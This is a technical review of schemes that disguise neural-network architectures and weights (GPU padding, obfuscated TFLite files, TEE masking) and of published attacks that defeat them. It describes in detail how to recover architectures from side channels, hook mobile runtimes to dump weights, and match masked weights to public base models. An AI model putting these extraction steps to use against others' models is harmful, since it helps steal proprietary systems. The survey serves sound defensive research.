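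The average layer error rate fell from 0.62 to 0.20 on 200 random networks that were not used to train the translator. A rate of 0.20 means about two mistakes in a ten-layer network. The average fell from 0.64 to 0.31 on the standard classifiers VGG-11, VGG-13, ResNet-20 and ResNet-32. NeuroUnlock requires privileged access to the GPU, and it was tested with perfectly recovered layer sizes, so the results may overstate its success in practice.

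Ahmadi and colleagues then used the recovered architectures for adversarial attacks, which alter images slightly so that a model misclassifies them. The attacker trains a substitute on the victim model's outputs, finds altered images that fool the substitute, and tries them on the victim. For VGG-11, the attack succeeded 98% of the time when the substitute had the original architecture and 0.3% of the time when it had the disguised one. With architectures recovered by NeuroUnlock, the success rate averaged 51.7% and reached 75% at best. The paper's summary gives 51.7% as the average gain, which is nearly the same because the rate with disguised architectures was close to zero.

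The comparison with the disguised architecture overstates the value of the recovery. A public ResNet-34 achieved 88% as a substitute without any eavesdropping. Other public models did worse, with 48% for Inception-V3 and 14% for GoogleNet, so an attacker wouldn't know in advance which to choose, but trying several is much easier than spying on a GPU.

### Random padding and similar layers

NeuroUnlock works because NeurObfuscator's choices follow patterns. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore proposed ReDLock, which applies branching, skipping and deepening to a layer at random, each with a 50% chance. It makes 20 versions of the network and keeps the one that causes the most prediction errors.

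In *DNN-Alias*, Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues (2023) tried instead to make all layers look alike. DNN-Alias measures how much computing time, memory reads and memory writes vary between operations and uses a genetic algorithm to reduce this variation. For example, it can split a large convolution into pieces that resemble the network's smaller layers. In ResNet-20, this lowered the standard deviation of the computing times by 32%.

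The table shows average results on the four standard classifiers. The last column gives the success rate of adversarial attacks on VGG-11 after the attacker used NeuroUnlock.

| Disguise | Layer error rate before NeuroUnlock | Layer error rate after NeuroUnlock | Adversarial success |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurObfuscator | 0.64 | 0.31 | 51.7% |
| ReDLock | 0.74 | 0.64 | 40% |
| DNN-Alias | 1.8 | 0.9 | 51% |

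Ahmadi and colleagues describe ReDLock as 2.16 times more resilient than NeurObfuscator, although the rounded error rates in the table give a factor of about 2.1. On random networks the difference in error rates was larger, 0.60 against 0.20. But ReDLock doubled the running time, whereas NeurObfuscator increased it by 37% in the same tests, so part of the advantage may come from more padding. Randomness also doesn't disguise the individual operations, because the two halves of a split layer still fit together whether or not the layer was chosen at random.

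DNN-Alias had the highest error rates. On 700 random networks with a 20% time budget, the rates before NeuroUnlock ranged from 0.3 to 3.5, so the protection varied widely. After NeuroUnlock, the average on the standard classifiers was 0.9 according to the paper's results and 1.1 according to its introduction. The paper counts only rates above 1 as secure, so only the second figure meets its threshold. The adversarial attack succeeded about as often as against NeurObfuscator, even though the recovered layer sequence was much less accurate.

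Compared with the original networks, the disguised networks had an average layer error rate of only 0.1, while the predictor's output had a rate of 1.8. Most of the apparent protection therefore came from the predictor's errors on unfamiliar traces. The predictor had been trained on 5,000 random networks made without DNN-Alias, and an attacker who trained it on disguised networks might do considerably better.

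*NeuroPlug* (2024) criticises padding because the chip has to read the dummy data at least once, and because making the number of memory accesses equal across layers slows the model down a lot. Shuffling the order of accesses doesn't solve the problem, since their number stays the same. *ObfusBFA* (2025), which adds random dummy operations to stop attackers from corrupting individual bits of a model, nevertheless cites obfuscation as an effective defence against architecture theft.

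### A wrong architecture can still be useful

All these tests assume that the less a reconstruction resembles the original network, the less it is worth to a thief. Zhou, Ren and Xu (2022) challenge this in *ObfuNAS* with the example of a network that had 77.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A disguise chosen to look as different as possible from the original reached 93.02% when its architecture was trained from scratch, so a thief who copied it would have ended up with a better network than the owner's.

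The example is somewhat artificial, since nobody would steal a 77% architecture when much better ones are public. The objection is stronger for good architectures, because a thief only needs the disguised version to train about as well as the original. Zhou, Ren and Xu therefore assume that the attacker reads the disguised architecture perfectly and trains it as skilfully as the owner would. Their tool searches for the disguised architecture with the lowest accuracy after such training, within a limit on extra computation.

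Besides widening and deepening the network, ObfuNAS replaces simple operations with trainable ones. For instance, an average pooling layer over a 3×3 area becomes a convolution whose nine weights are all 1/9. The owner knows the right weights, but a thief has to find them by training. ObfuNAS also adds shortcuts that the owner's version multiplies by zero. These add almost no computation, but they change how a thief's copy learns.

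The effect was small. The table compares the owner's accuracy with the accuracy a thief could get by training the disguised architecture, for three networks from a public collection tested on CIFAR-10.

| Owner's network | Thief, ObfuNAS disguise | Thief, NeurObfuscator disguise |
|---|---|---|
| 84.61% | 82.65% | 87.11% |
| 89.63% | 87.02% | 91.73% |
| 93.67% | 92.94% | 93.53% |

ObfuNAS lowered the thief's accuracy by at most 2.6 percentage points. For eight larger networks tested on ImageNet, a much bigger set of photographs, accuracy fell by at most 0.4 points and sometimes rose slightly. Zhou, Ren and Xu argue that even one point matters to people who design architectures. A thief who wants a working product would hardly notice the loss, and could also remove suspicious shortcuts or try a few variations before training.

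In Ahmadi and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, VGG-11 trained in its NeurObfuscator disguise stayed near 10% accuracy, no better than guessing. Extra layers probably do more harm to VGG-11 because it lacks the shortcuts that make deep networks easier to train. Padding can make a stolen architecture useless, but a high layer error rate doesn't guarantee it, so the owner has to train the disguised architecture to find out.

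### Language models and newer GPUs

The tests of NeurObfuscator, NeuroUnlock, ReDLock, DNN-Alias and ObfuNAS date from 2021 to 2023 and cover mostly small image classifiers. Attacks have since extended to transformers. *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) identified transformers from a GPU's power use and temperature, which an ordinary user can read with NVIDIA's standard monitoring tool. From two-minute recordings on a data-centre GPU, its classifier recognised the family of a language model 95% of the time and of a vision model 91% of the time. It also identified the number of layers and attention heads with 100% accuracy. However, it only had to choose among configurations from its training data, which is easier than reconstructing an unknown network. NVIDIA responded that operators should switch off these readings where security matters.

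An eavesdropper may also be able to read the weights themselves. In *CloakLM*, Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out that common software stores a language model's weights in large, continuous blocks of GPU memory, so raw memory contents or the traffic between processor and GPU can be enough to rebuild the model. Padding does little against this attacker, who can see which weights are zero. CloakLM instead scatters fragments of the weights across memory and keeps the map of their locations secret. Jain and colleagues describe their aim as "cost imposition, not secrecy", and an attacker who obtains the map can defeat the defence. Even without the map, someone with the public base model might match many of the fragments to their original places.

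Newer GPUs close some of these gaps with encryption. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), NVIDIA's H100 can encrypt traffic to and from the processor but not its own memory, and the newer B100 encrypts both. Jain and colleagues, however, write that the B100's generation still leaves weights in memory unencrypted. Encryption also would not hide how busy the connections are. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and Nazaraliyev (2025) used contention on the links between GPUs to tell 18 scientific and deep-learning programs apart. This reveals which program is running, but much less about its layers than a detailed trace does.

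Transformers may also be harder to pad without much extra computation. Most repeat a layer of the same shape many times, so a few split or widened layers would stand out in a detailed trace. Complete dummy layers would blend in, but adding 8 to a 32-layer model would increase the computation in the layers by about 25%.

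## Disguised model files in mobile apps

An app that works offline contains its network as a file, so an attacker who can install the app can get the file without spying on the hardware. Developers have tried to disguise these files so that standard software can't read them. This hinders people who only examine the file, but the network still has to do its real calculation whenever the app runs, and an attacker can record this.

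### What a model file contains

Many Android apps use TensorFlow Lite (TFLite, now also called LiteRT) to run trained networks on phones. The network is stored in a .tflite file, which a software library reads and runs. The file contains the trained weights and lists the network's operators (steps such as a convolution or a softmax) and tensors (the arrays of numbers that the operators use and produce). It also records each operator's settings, each tensor's name and shape, and which tensors each operator reads and writes.

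Standard tools can parse all this because a public schema describes how the file is organised. Anyone can use the schema to turn the file into readable text. Converters can also read the network through TFLite's public functions and save it in another format. A converted copy can let an attacker compute gradients, which TFLite can't do. Gradients show how the output responds to small changes in the input, which makes it much easier to craft inputs that fool the network.

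### ModelObfuscator's five steps

The tool in *ModelObfuscator* changes the file and the library together. TFLite is open source and lets developers add their own operators, so the tool can build a private version of the library to go with the disguised file. It takes five steps:

1. Renaming: every operator gets its own random name. A convolution called Conv2D might become "Tozwyu", and the next convolution gets a different name, so an attacker can't see that they are of the same type.
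2. Moving the parameters: the tool takes each operator's weights out of the file and writes them into the library's program code.
3. Hiding the structure: the file declares false output sizes, which are either random or all as large as the largest real one.
4. Random shortcuts: the tool lists one operator's output as an extra input to a later operator, which doesn't use it.
5. Random extra layers: the tool inserts operators whose outputs have no effect on the result.

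To make the renamed convolution work, the tool copies the library's source code for convolutions, names the copy "Tozwyu", inserts that layer's weights and recompiles the library. When the new library finds "Tozwyu" in the file, it runs this copy and ignores the false sizes and unused inputs, so the network gives the same answer as before. Unlike permutation or scaling, the five steps don't change the value of any weight.

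### Ten models and five reading tools

The test used ten models: two from Android apps, one for recognising fruit and one for diagnosing skin cancer, and eight from a public collection. On 1,000 random inputs, every disguised model gave exactly the same outputs as its original, even with 30 shortcuts and 30 extra layers.

Three converters could each read at least nine of the ten undisguised models, and a tool that parses the file directly could read all ten. A fifth tool, Smart App Attack, looks for a public model with similar structure and weights, and found the right one for eight models. After all five disguising steps, none of these tools succeeded on any model.

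Any one of the five steps was enough to stop the converters and the parser. Adding a shortcut, for example, leaves all the weights in the file, so these tools probably failed only because the file no longer followed the format they expected, and a programmer could adapt them. Smart App Attack was harder to stop. Only moving the parameters had any effect on its own, reducing the attack's successes from eight to two.

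The disguise made the models about 1% slower and increased their peak memory use by about 20%. It also added 3.2 to 59.8 megabytes to the software that an app must include, mostly because each renamed operator needs its own copy of the code.

*ModelObfuscator* acknowledges that an attacker could reverse-engineer the compiled library by hand, and recommends ordinary code obfuscation to make this more laborious. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*, write that the tool does not withstand code analysis, although they are promoting a rival scheme.

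### Recording the model while it runs

Taking the library apart is static observation, in which the attacker examines the files without running them. In run-time observation, the attacker runs the app and records what happens inside it, usually by instrumentation, which means adding instructions to the running program. These added instructions, called a hook, might save a copy of the data each time the program calls a certain function.

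Run-time observation also defeats most encryption. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) explains that most software for running models is open source, so an attacker can find the function that loads the model and hook it. This works even if the app downloads the model each time. The attacker needs privileged access to the phone, but Huang and colleagues consider this practical because attackers can use their own phones. However, *THEMIS* (2025), a study of watermarks for mobile models, reports that run-time observation failed on apps that used unfamiliar decryption functions, because the memory areas where the decrypted model should have appeared stayed empty.

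Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *DynaMO*, used instrumentation against ModelObfuscator, which all of them had helped to create. Their attack tool, DLModelExplorer, relies on the fact that the library has to find the right code and the right weights for every operator, whatever its name. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on artificial inputs and note which function the library calls for each operator. The function for "Tozwyu" has "Tozwyu" in its name.
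2. Hook the point where this function loads its weights into memory, and save them. TFLite builds weight tensors in the same way for every type of operator, so the attacker doesn't have to understand the rest of the code.
3. Replace one operator at a time with an instruction that copies its input to its output. If the result stays the same, the operator was a fake.
4. Identify the type of each remaining operator. If it has weights, the sizes of its input, weights and output usually give it away. For example, a 3×3 convolution that moves two pixels at a time, with one pixel of padding, turns a 224×224 image into a 112×112 one. If it has no weights, try known operators on the recorded input until one gives the recorded output.

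Zhou and colleagues tested this on the same ten models. They left out the false sizes and the shortcuts because they considered these the easiest to undo. TFLite reports the real sizes while the model runs, and an attacker can remove a shortcut and check whether the model still works.

DLModelExplorer extracted 98.76% of the weight tensors, correctly classified 99.89% of the operators as real or fake, and identified the type of 98.39% of those it classified as real. The paper's abstract and detailed results agree on the first two figures, but its introduction gives 100% and 99.87%, respectively. The attack took 5 to 20 minutes per model and needed at most two runs of the model for each layer.

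Requiring a secret extra input, as the MindSpore platform does, is not much better. Zhou and colleagues point out that the app has to supply this input, so an attacker can find it there.

### How DynaMO couples operators

Zhou and colleagues' defence, DynaMO, changes the weights themselves, so that a hook no longer records the original values. It multiplies an operator's weights and biases by a secret number $a$ and builds the compensating division into the weights of a later operator. If the next operator explicitly divided its input by $a$ instead, an attacker could spot the division, since ordinary operators don't contain one, and read off $a$.

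Suppose one operator computes $3x + 5$ and the next computes $2y + 1$. With $a = 1/2$, they become $1.5x + 2.5$ and $4y + 1$. For $x = 1$, the original operators give 8 and then 17, and the disguised ones give 4 and then 17. Both disguised operators look normal. DynaMO keeps the weights of any linear operators between the two and multiplies their biases by $a$.

Activations complicate this. Networks on phones often use ReLU6, which works like ReLU but also replaces every value above 6 by 6. TFLite usually combines it with the preceding convolution, so DynaMO can't insert anything between them. It adds a new operator afterwards, which divides by $a$ and applies ReLU6 again:

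$$\mathrm{ReLU6}\left(\tfrac{1}{a}\,\mathrm{ReLU6}(az)\right) = \mathrm{ReLU6}(z) \quad \text{for } 0 < a < 1.$$

If $z = 10$ and $a = 1/2$, the inner ReLU6 gives 5, dividing by $a$ gives 10, and the outer ReLU6 reduces this to 6, the same as in the original network. A factor above 1 would not work. With $z = 4$ and $a = 2$, the inner ReLU6 would reduce 8 to 6, and the result would be 3 instead of 4.

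When DLModelExplorer replaces an added operator with a copying instruction, the network's output now changes, so the tool wrongly classifies the operator as real. DynaMO chooses the operator pairs and the factors at random, and can rescale the same operator several times.

Zhou and colleagues ran DLModelExplorer again on the ten models, with up to 30 added operators in each. The table also includes the average overhead on a phone or workstation, measured with 20 extra layers.

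| | ModelObfuscator | DynaMO |
|---|---|---|
| Weight tensors extracted | 98.76% | 52.52% |
| Operators correctly classified as real or added | 99.89% | 60.04% |
| Operator types correctly identified | 98.39% | 57.60% |
| Extra running time on a phone | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Extra memory on a workstation | 25% | 28% |

### What the lower extraction rate means

These figures overstate DynaMO's protection, because a weight tensor counts as extracted only if all its entries are within 0.0001 of the originals. If DynaMO halves every weight in a tensor, it counts as hidden, even though an attacker who reads it knows the weights up to a common scaling factor. DynaMO doesn't block the hooks, so DLModelExplorer probably recorded rescaled versions of most of the "hidden" tensors.

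As with any rescaled network, an attacker may not need the original values. An attacker who records every operator, including the added ones, can rebuild a network with the same outputs and the same gradients with respect to the input. The rebuilt network is just as useful for crafting inputs that fool the app.

The attacker would still need to know what each operator does, and the figures for this are also misleading. DLModelExplorer recognised only 0.5% of the added operators as added and classified nearly all other operators as real, so its 60% accuracy is roughly the share of real operators in the disguised models. For three of the ten models, the percentage of operator types it identified exactly matched its classification accuracy, which suggests that it still identified the real operators in those models and failed only on the added ones.

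Someone could probably also remove the disguise. They can find $a$ from an operator that only divides by $a$, because its output is always the same multiple of its input, except where ReLU6 cuts values off. Where DynaMO has rescaled two existing operators without a ReLU6 between them, rescaling to standard length, as for the canonical form, removes the factor. This is easier because DynaMO uses one factor for a whole operator rather than one for each neuron. If the app's network comes from a public model, comparing the two sets of weights gives the factor directly.

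Zhou and colleagues argue that attackers can't detect the rescaling unless they know the original weights, but they tested DynaMO only against DLModelExplorer, an attack they had designed earlier and left unchanged. The attacker therefore knew nothing about the defence, as in the first tests of architecture padding. No attack designed specifically for DynaMO appears to have been published.

Song and colleagues came closest to an independent test of DynaMO. They ran DLModelExplorer on it and extracted 51.6% of the weights, which confirms the original figure but with the same tool. For their own scheme, which also rescales pairs of operators, the rate was 48.9% whether or not the model depended on a user's key. The key-dependent version gives wrong results without the key's factors, so the extraction rate doesn't measure whether the attacker ends up with a working model.

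Rescaling can also slow a model more than it did in DynaMO's tests. Song and colleagues' scheme without the key raised the average running time of six image classifiers from 209 to 390 milliseconds. The increase was largest for the ResNet models.

Huang and colleagues' July 2026 survey presents DynaMO as the answer to DLModelExplorer, but it relies on Zhou and colleagues' own figures. The survey's general objection to disguised models, described earlier, explicitly covers coupled operators too. Another defence in the survey, CustomDLCoder, replaces the model file with generated C or C++ code. This removes the file that an attacker would look for, but the code still has to use the weights when it runs, and hiding them then requires hardware that the phone's owner can't observe.

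### One phone is enough

Everyone who installs an app normally gets the same network, so an attacker needs to extract it only once. Zhang and colleagues point out that inputs designed to fool one copy will also fool all the others. ModelObfuscator and DynaMO can't prevent this even if every user gets a different disguise, because every copy still computes the same function.

Zhang and colleagues' own scheme, VeilNN, therefore gives each user a network that behaves slightly differently. It adds groups of neurons that cancel each other out, makes small changes to the weights, and splits or merges layers. At the recommended settings, this changed performance on the original task by 3.3% on average. Inputs designed to fool one copy fooled other copies 45.5% of the time. The rate was 80% when the attacker had the original network, so the owner has to keep the original secret. Zhang and colleagues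 also warn that someone who collects copies from several phones could estimate the original weights statistically, so they rearrange the layers to make the copies harder to compare.

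## Permuted and rescaled weights on an untrusted GPU

A phone's owner can record every step of a model that runs in an ordinary app, but a TEE can hide some of the steps. If the TEE keeps the key and does part of the calculation, the owner has only the disguised weights on the GPU, not a complete working model. Most such systems disguise the weights by permuting and rescaling them. This gives a fine-tuned model almost no protection, because an attacker can compare the disguised weights with those of the public base model.

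### How the TEE and the GPU share the work

Let $W$ be the private weights of a linear layer and $X$ its input, with one row for each token. The TEE and the GPU compute $XW$ together:

1. Before the model runs, the TEE or the model's owner turns $W$ into a disguised matrix $\widetilde W$ and loads it onto the GPU.
2. The TEE adds random numbers to $X$, so that the GPU can't read the input, and sends the result to the GPU.
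3. The GPU multiplies what it receives by $\widetilde W$ and returns the product.
4. The TEE removes the effects of the disguise and the random numbers, which leaves $XW$.
5. The TEE applies the activation, normalisation or softmax that comes next and prepares the input of the following layer.

The TEE runs the nonlinear steps itself because applying them to disguised values can destroy information it needs to recover the true values. Suppose the true value is 4 and the disguise subtracts 10, so the GPU holds −6. The TEE can add 10 to get 4 back. But if the GPU applies ReLU first, the TEE receives 0 and can't recover the original value.

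Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Game of Arrows* that these nonlinear steps make up less than 8% of a transformer's operations, while multiplications by weights make up about 66% and multiplications inside attention about 25%. They also timed GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on a computer with an Intel TEE and an older NVIDIA GPU. One input took 23.3 seconds entirely inside the TEE and 4.3 seconds when the GPU did the multiplications with undisguised weights.

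The random numbers in step 2 are a one-time pad, so the TEE uses each set only once. Suppose the input is 5, the weight is 3 and the random number is 7. The GPU receives 12 and returns 36, and the TEE subtracts 7 · 3 = 21 to get 15. The TEE or the owner can compute the 21 in advance because it doesn't depend on the input. Real systems use whole numbers and keep only the remainder after division by a large prime, so the padded value reveals nothing about the input.

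A device that runs its model often will use up its pads. *No Privacy Left Outside* uses the same technique, and when reviewers raised this problem, Zhang and colleagues replied that the device can fetch new pads from the owner when it is about to run out. Reusing random numbers instead is dangerous because it allows the attack demonstrated in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026).

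The TEE can also check the GPU's results with little computation. It picks a secret random vector $s$, computes $Ws$ in advance, and tests whether $(XW)s$ equals $X(Ws)$. A wrong product will almost certainly fail this test.

### Why the mask can't be fully random

If $X$ has $l$ rows and $W$ has $n$ rows and $n$ columns, computing $XW$ takes $ln^2$ multiplications. Using the GPU makes sense only if the TEE's share of the work is much smaller than this. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, by Zhou and colleagues, requires every disguise to meet this condition.

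The table shows how much work the TEE needs to undo various disguises for 100 tokens and $n = 768$. The original multiplication takes 59 million operations.

| Disguise | Multiplications or divisions in the TEE |
|---|---|
| Permuted columns | None, only copying |
| A different scaling factor for each column | 77,000 |
| Mask with 1% nonzero entries | 590,000 |
| Mask of rank 8 | 1.2 million |
| Fully random mask | 59 million |

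The low-rank mask takes little compute to apply because it is a product $AB^\top$ of two narrow matrices, so the TEE can compute $XA$ first and then multiply the small result by $B^\top$. A fully random mask $M$ can't be factored this way, so a TEE fast enough to compute $XM$ wouldn't need the GPU at all. Zhang and colleagues put a TEE's speed at about a thirtieth of a GPU's.

The TEE prepares the pads in advance, but it can't do the same with $XM$ because $X$ arrives only when somebody uses the model. It also can't have the GPU compute $XM$ without revealing $M$, which an attacker could subtract from $W + M$ to recover $W$.

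Attention has a similar problem, as Wang and colleagues point out. It multiplies queries $Q$ by keys $K$, and both depend on the input. If the TEE adds random matrices $R$ and $S$ to them, the GPU computes

$$(Q+R)(K+S)^\top = QK^\top + QS^\top + RK^\top + RS^\top.$$

To recover $QK^\top$, the TEE would have to compute the second and third terms itself, and each takes as much work as $QK^\top$.

### Five designs and their formulas

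Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) built *ShadowNet*, an early attempt to hide weights within these limits, for image classifiers on phones. On their test board, secure applications had 14 megabytes of memory, while the classifier AlexNet needs 242. Later designs used similar or simpler formulas. In the table, $Y$ is the GPU's product after the TEE has removed the pad.

| Design | Weights on the GPU | Result restored by the TEE |
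|---|---|---|
| SOTER | $\mu W$ | $Y/\mu$ |
| ShadowNet | $W\Lambda + F$, in a random order | $(Y - XF)\Lambda^{-1}$, after restoring the order |
| TransLinkGuard | $W\Pi$ | $Y\Pi^{-1}$ |
| TSQP | $W'/s$ | $sY$ |
| GroupCover | $[W_1A_1, \dots, W_kA_k]\,\Pi$ | Undo $\Pi$, then multiply each group by $A_i^{-1}$ |

SOTER multiplies a whole layer by one secret number $\mu$, which it changes from time to time. This hides very little, so SOTER also keeps some layers entirely inside the TEE, about 20% in the usual setting.

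ShadowNet multiplies each column by its own factor, using the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$, and adds a random mask from $F$. The GPU computes $XF$ so that the TEE doesn't have to. For a layer with 64 filters (the columns of a convolutional layer), ShadowNet creates 12 random masks and adds one of them to each filter. It then shuffles the 12 masks among the disguised filters and has the GPU compute all 76 results, without revealing which ones come from masks. The TEE stores the shuffled order and uses it to subtract the right mask's result from each disguised filter's result.

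TransLinkGuard only reorders the columns, with a different permutation $\Pi$ for each layer. KV-Shield and CoreGuard use the same formula, but CoreGuard uses one permutation for all layers.

TSQP is meant for quantised models, which store weights as small integers together with a scaling factor $s$. The GPU gets the integers and the TEE keeps $s$. Since a secret factor alone is a weak disguise, TSQP also adds a term to the training loss that pushes the weights away from those of the public base model. The resulting weights are $W'$.

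GroupCover divides the columns into $k$ groups and mixes the columns in each group with a secret invertible matrix $A_i$. For example, it could replace two columns with their sum and difference, and the TEE can recover both originals. Undoing the mixing takes $ln^2/k$ multiplications. With 8 groups, the TEE in the earlier example does 7.4 million, about 96 times as many operations as for scaling. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) cites this kind of overhead as the reason lightweight designs usually scale, permute or add structured masks instead.

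The simpler disguises are fast. In Wang and colleagues' test with GPT2-XL, TSQP took 4.4 seconds, almost the same as without a disguise, and ShadowNet took 6.0 seconds. The slowdown was greater on phone hardware, where Sun and colleagues report that ShadowNet increased running times by 61% to 221% compared with unprotected models.

### Subtracting ShadowNet's masks

Sun and colleagues wanted to prevent an attacker from learning anything about the weights beyond what the model's answers reveal, and they gave a formal security analysis. Three years later, Zhang and colleagues removed the disguise using only the exposed weights and a public model.

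Their attack relies on the masks also being on the GPU. Suppose the mask (9, −6) is added to two real filters, (0.3, 0.1) and (−0.2, 0.4). The GPU then holds (9.3, −5.9), (8.8, −5.6) and the mask itself, and subtracting the mask from the other two vectors recovers the filters. An attacker who doesn't know which vector is the mask can try every pair, which takes 2,850 subtractions for 76 vectors. The difference is large if the two vectors contain different masks, but a shared mask cancels and leaves small numbers, which are either a real filter or the difference between two real filters. Zhang and colleagues kept the pairs whose difference had a variance below 0.01 and then discarded the redundant ones.

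This recovers the filters but not their order. To find the order, they compared each filter with those in the same layer of the public model and gave it the position of the closest one. This placed more than 95% of the filters correctly. Finally, they trained the reconstructed model on a small number of the private model's answers.

The ShadowNet they attacked has masks and a permutation, but their description leaves out its scaling factors. Scaling would make distance an unreliable way to compare filters, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who ignores the filters' lengths.

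Zhang and colleagues tested three image classifiers on four datasets. They report that the surrogate models were on average 4.28 times as accurate as a black-box attacker's, the same ratio as with no protection. (The 4.24 quoted earlier comes from the paper's introduction.) However, the twelve individual results against ShadowNet average only about 4.0. The attack did poorly on AlexNet with the STL10 images, reaching 36% accuracy, compared with 77% for an attacker who had the undisguised weights. In most other cases the difference was no more than a few percentage points.

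SOTER did slightly better, with an average of 3.76, because some of its layers never leave the TEE. Zhang and colleagues then tried keeping more of the model in the TEE, both for SOTER and for three designs that expose some weights without disguise. The TEE had to do 82% to 95% of the computation on average, depending on the design, to bring the attacker down to the black-box baseline. This share varied so much between models and datasets that an owner would have to find it by experiment.

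### Training the private part separately

Zhang and colleagues concluded that owners should separate the private part of a model before training it. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights throughout the network, so afterwards any layer on the GPU may contain private information. Their alternative, TEESlice, leaves the public model's weights unchanged and adds small new layers, called slices. Only the slices are trained on the private data. The GPU holds the undisguised public weights, and the slices stay in the TEE.

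TEESlice first adds many slices to the public model. Each slice connects two nearby layers and is about 18 times smaller than a normal layer. Training gives every slice a number that measures its importance. TEESlice then repeatedly removes the least important slices and retrains the rest, as long as the model stays accurate enough. With the slices that remained, the TEE did about 5% of the computation on average.

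An attacker who knew the structure of the slices reached 1.23 times the black-box accuracy on average, compared with 3.76 times for SOTER. The one-time pad is still necessary, because without it an attacker could use the data passing between the GPU and the slices to work out what the slices do.

TEESlice was less accurate than the ordinary fine-tuned model in five of the twelve cases and more accurate in the other seven. The biggest drop was for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, from 79.9% to 76.8%, although the pruning was supposed to keep the loss within 1%. TEESlice also slows the model down. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 processed 289 images a second without protection, 64 with TEESlice and 8 when run entirely inside the TEE. An owner who already has a fine-tuned model can't convert it and has to train the slices from scratch.

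### GPUs with their own TEEs

Another way to avoid disguising weights is to use a GPU that has its own TEE. With NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs, the processor's protected area can extend to the GPU, so the whole model runs inside it without exposing the weights to the machine's operator.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the slowdown by running the same models with and without this protection on a server with eight B200 GPUs. With well-chosen settings, a language model with 229 billion parameters ran about 1.5% slower on four GPUs and about 3% slower on eight. With standard software that lacked these settings, the slowdown was 30 to 40%. Training was 10 to 13% slower. Most of the slowdown came from encrypting commands and data sent to and between the GPUs, while the calculations themselves ran at nearly the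 same speed.

Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, did not test whether the protection is secure. They describe the weights as encrypted in the GPU's memory as well, but Jain and colleagues dispute this.

For a company that rents servers, a protected GPU seems a much better choice than a disguise if the hardware works as intended. Protected GPUs don't help with phones, laptops or older graphics cards. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they were not yet widely available, and in September 2026 Zhou and colleagues still treated NVIDIA's as outside the scope of on-device protection. Owners who want a finished model to run quickly on a customer's own device still have a reason to disguise its weights.

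### Fine-tuning barely turns the columns

Wang and colleagues' attack, ArrowMatch, works against all the lightweight designs because it uses only the directions of the columns of $W$. Permutation changes the columns' order and scaling changes their lengths, but neither changes their directions. Fine-tuning changes the directions only slightly, because the private model depends on abilities that the base model already has. An attacker can therefore match each disguised column to whichever of the base model's public columns points in nearly the same direction.

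To compare directions, Wang and colleagues use the cosine distance

$$d(u, v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

Cosine distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for opposite ones. Multiplying either vector by a positive number doesn't change the distance.

In three fine-tuned models, this distance averaged 0.0006, or about 2 degrees, between a private column and the public column it came from. The next closest public column was at 0.80, or about 78 degrees, and a randomly chosen column was at 0.995, almost a right angle. The gap is so large that an attacker will rarely match a private column to the wrong public one.

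ShadowNet's masks change the directions of the weight columns, but an attacker can subtract the masks first, as Zhang and colleagues did. GroupCover's changes are harder to undo. If a column is the sum of two original columns of similar length, it points roughly halfway between them and has no single counterpart in the public model. Wang and colleagues left GroupCover out of their tests because of its overhead, so ArrowMatch's success is not evidence against GroupCover. Their design, ArrowCloak, changes the columns' directions with less overhead by adding a shared vector.

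### Matching the columns

ArrowMatch processes each disguised matrix in two steps. The first finds the order of the columns. For each disguised column $\tilde w_i$, the attacker computes the cosine distance to every public column $p_j$ in the same layer and chooses the closest:

$$\sigma(i) = \arg\min_j d(\tilde w_i, p_j).$$

The attacker then moves the disguised column to position $\sigma(i)$.

The second step finds the column lengths. Fine-tuning also changes a column's length only slightly, so the attacker first multiplies each disguised column by $\|p_{\sigma(i)}\| / \|\tilde w_i\|$, which gives it the length of its public counterpart. The result is a complete model that is already close to the private one. The attacker then trains it on a small amount of data labelled by the private model, which corrects the remaining errors.

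Suppose the public columns are (1, 0) and (0, 1). After fine-tuning, the private columns are (0.99, 0.05) and (0.04, 1). The TEE multiplies the first by 3 and the second by 0.5, swaps them, and exposes (0.02, 0.5) and (2.97, 0.15). The cosine distances are:

| Exposed column | Distance to (1, 0) | Distance to (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.02, 0.5) | 0.96 | 0.0008 |
| (2.97, 0.15) | 0.0013 | 0.95 |

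The first exposed column clearly belongs in the second position and the other in the first. Rescaling both to length 1, the length of the public columns, gives (0.999, 0.050) and (0.040, 0.999). The private columns were (0.99, 0.05) and (0.04, 1), so the attacker has recovered them with an error of less than 1% before doing any training.

The attack needs so little data because its first step leaves few values to estimate. A matrix with 768 rows and columns has about 590,000 weights. Once the attacker has matched all the columns, their directions are exactly right, and only the 768 column lengths are still uncertain.

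Negative factors can make the matching slightly harder. Sun and colleagues draw ShadowNet's factors from an interval symmetric around zero, so about half of them reverse their column. A reversed column's distance to the right public column is close to 2 instead of 0. An attacker can counter this by also comparing the negative of each exposed column.

### Results on four models

Wang and colleagues tested ArrowMatch against five disguises: SOTER, ShadowNet, TransLinkGuard, TSQP and Tempo, which permutes and scales the columns. The disguised models were the image classifier ViT-Base and the language models BERT-Base, GPT2-Base and GPT2-XL. The tests covered three image datasets and four language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is positive. The attacker had the private model's answers to a set of examples less than 1% the size of the owner's training set.

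The first step put at least 99.98% of the columns in the right position for ViT-Base, and all of them for BERT-Base and GPT2-Base. After the second step, the recovered lengths were more than 98% accurate. On average, the surrogate models were 1.67 times as accurate as a black-box attacker's, compared with 1.70 times for an attacker with the undisguised weights.

The table shows the surrogates' accuracy for one task per model. The tasks are to identify dishes in photographs (Food101), to determine whether a sentence contains the answer to a question (QNLI), to determine whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), and to classify a sentence as positive or negative (SST-2).

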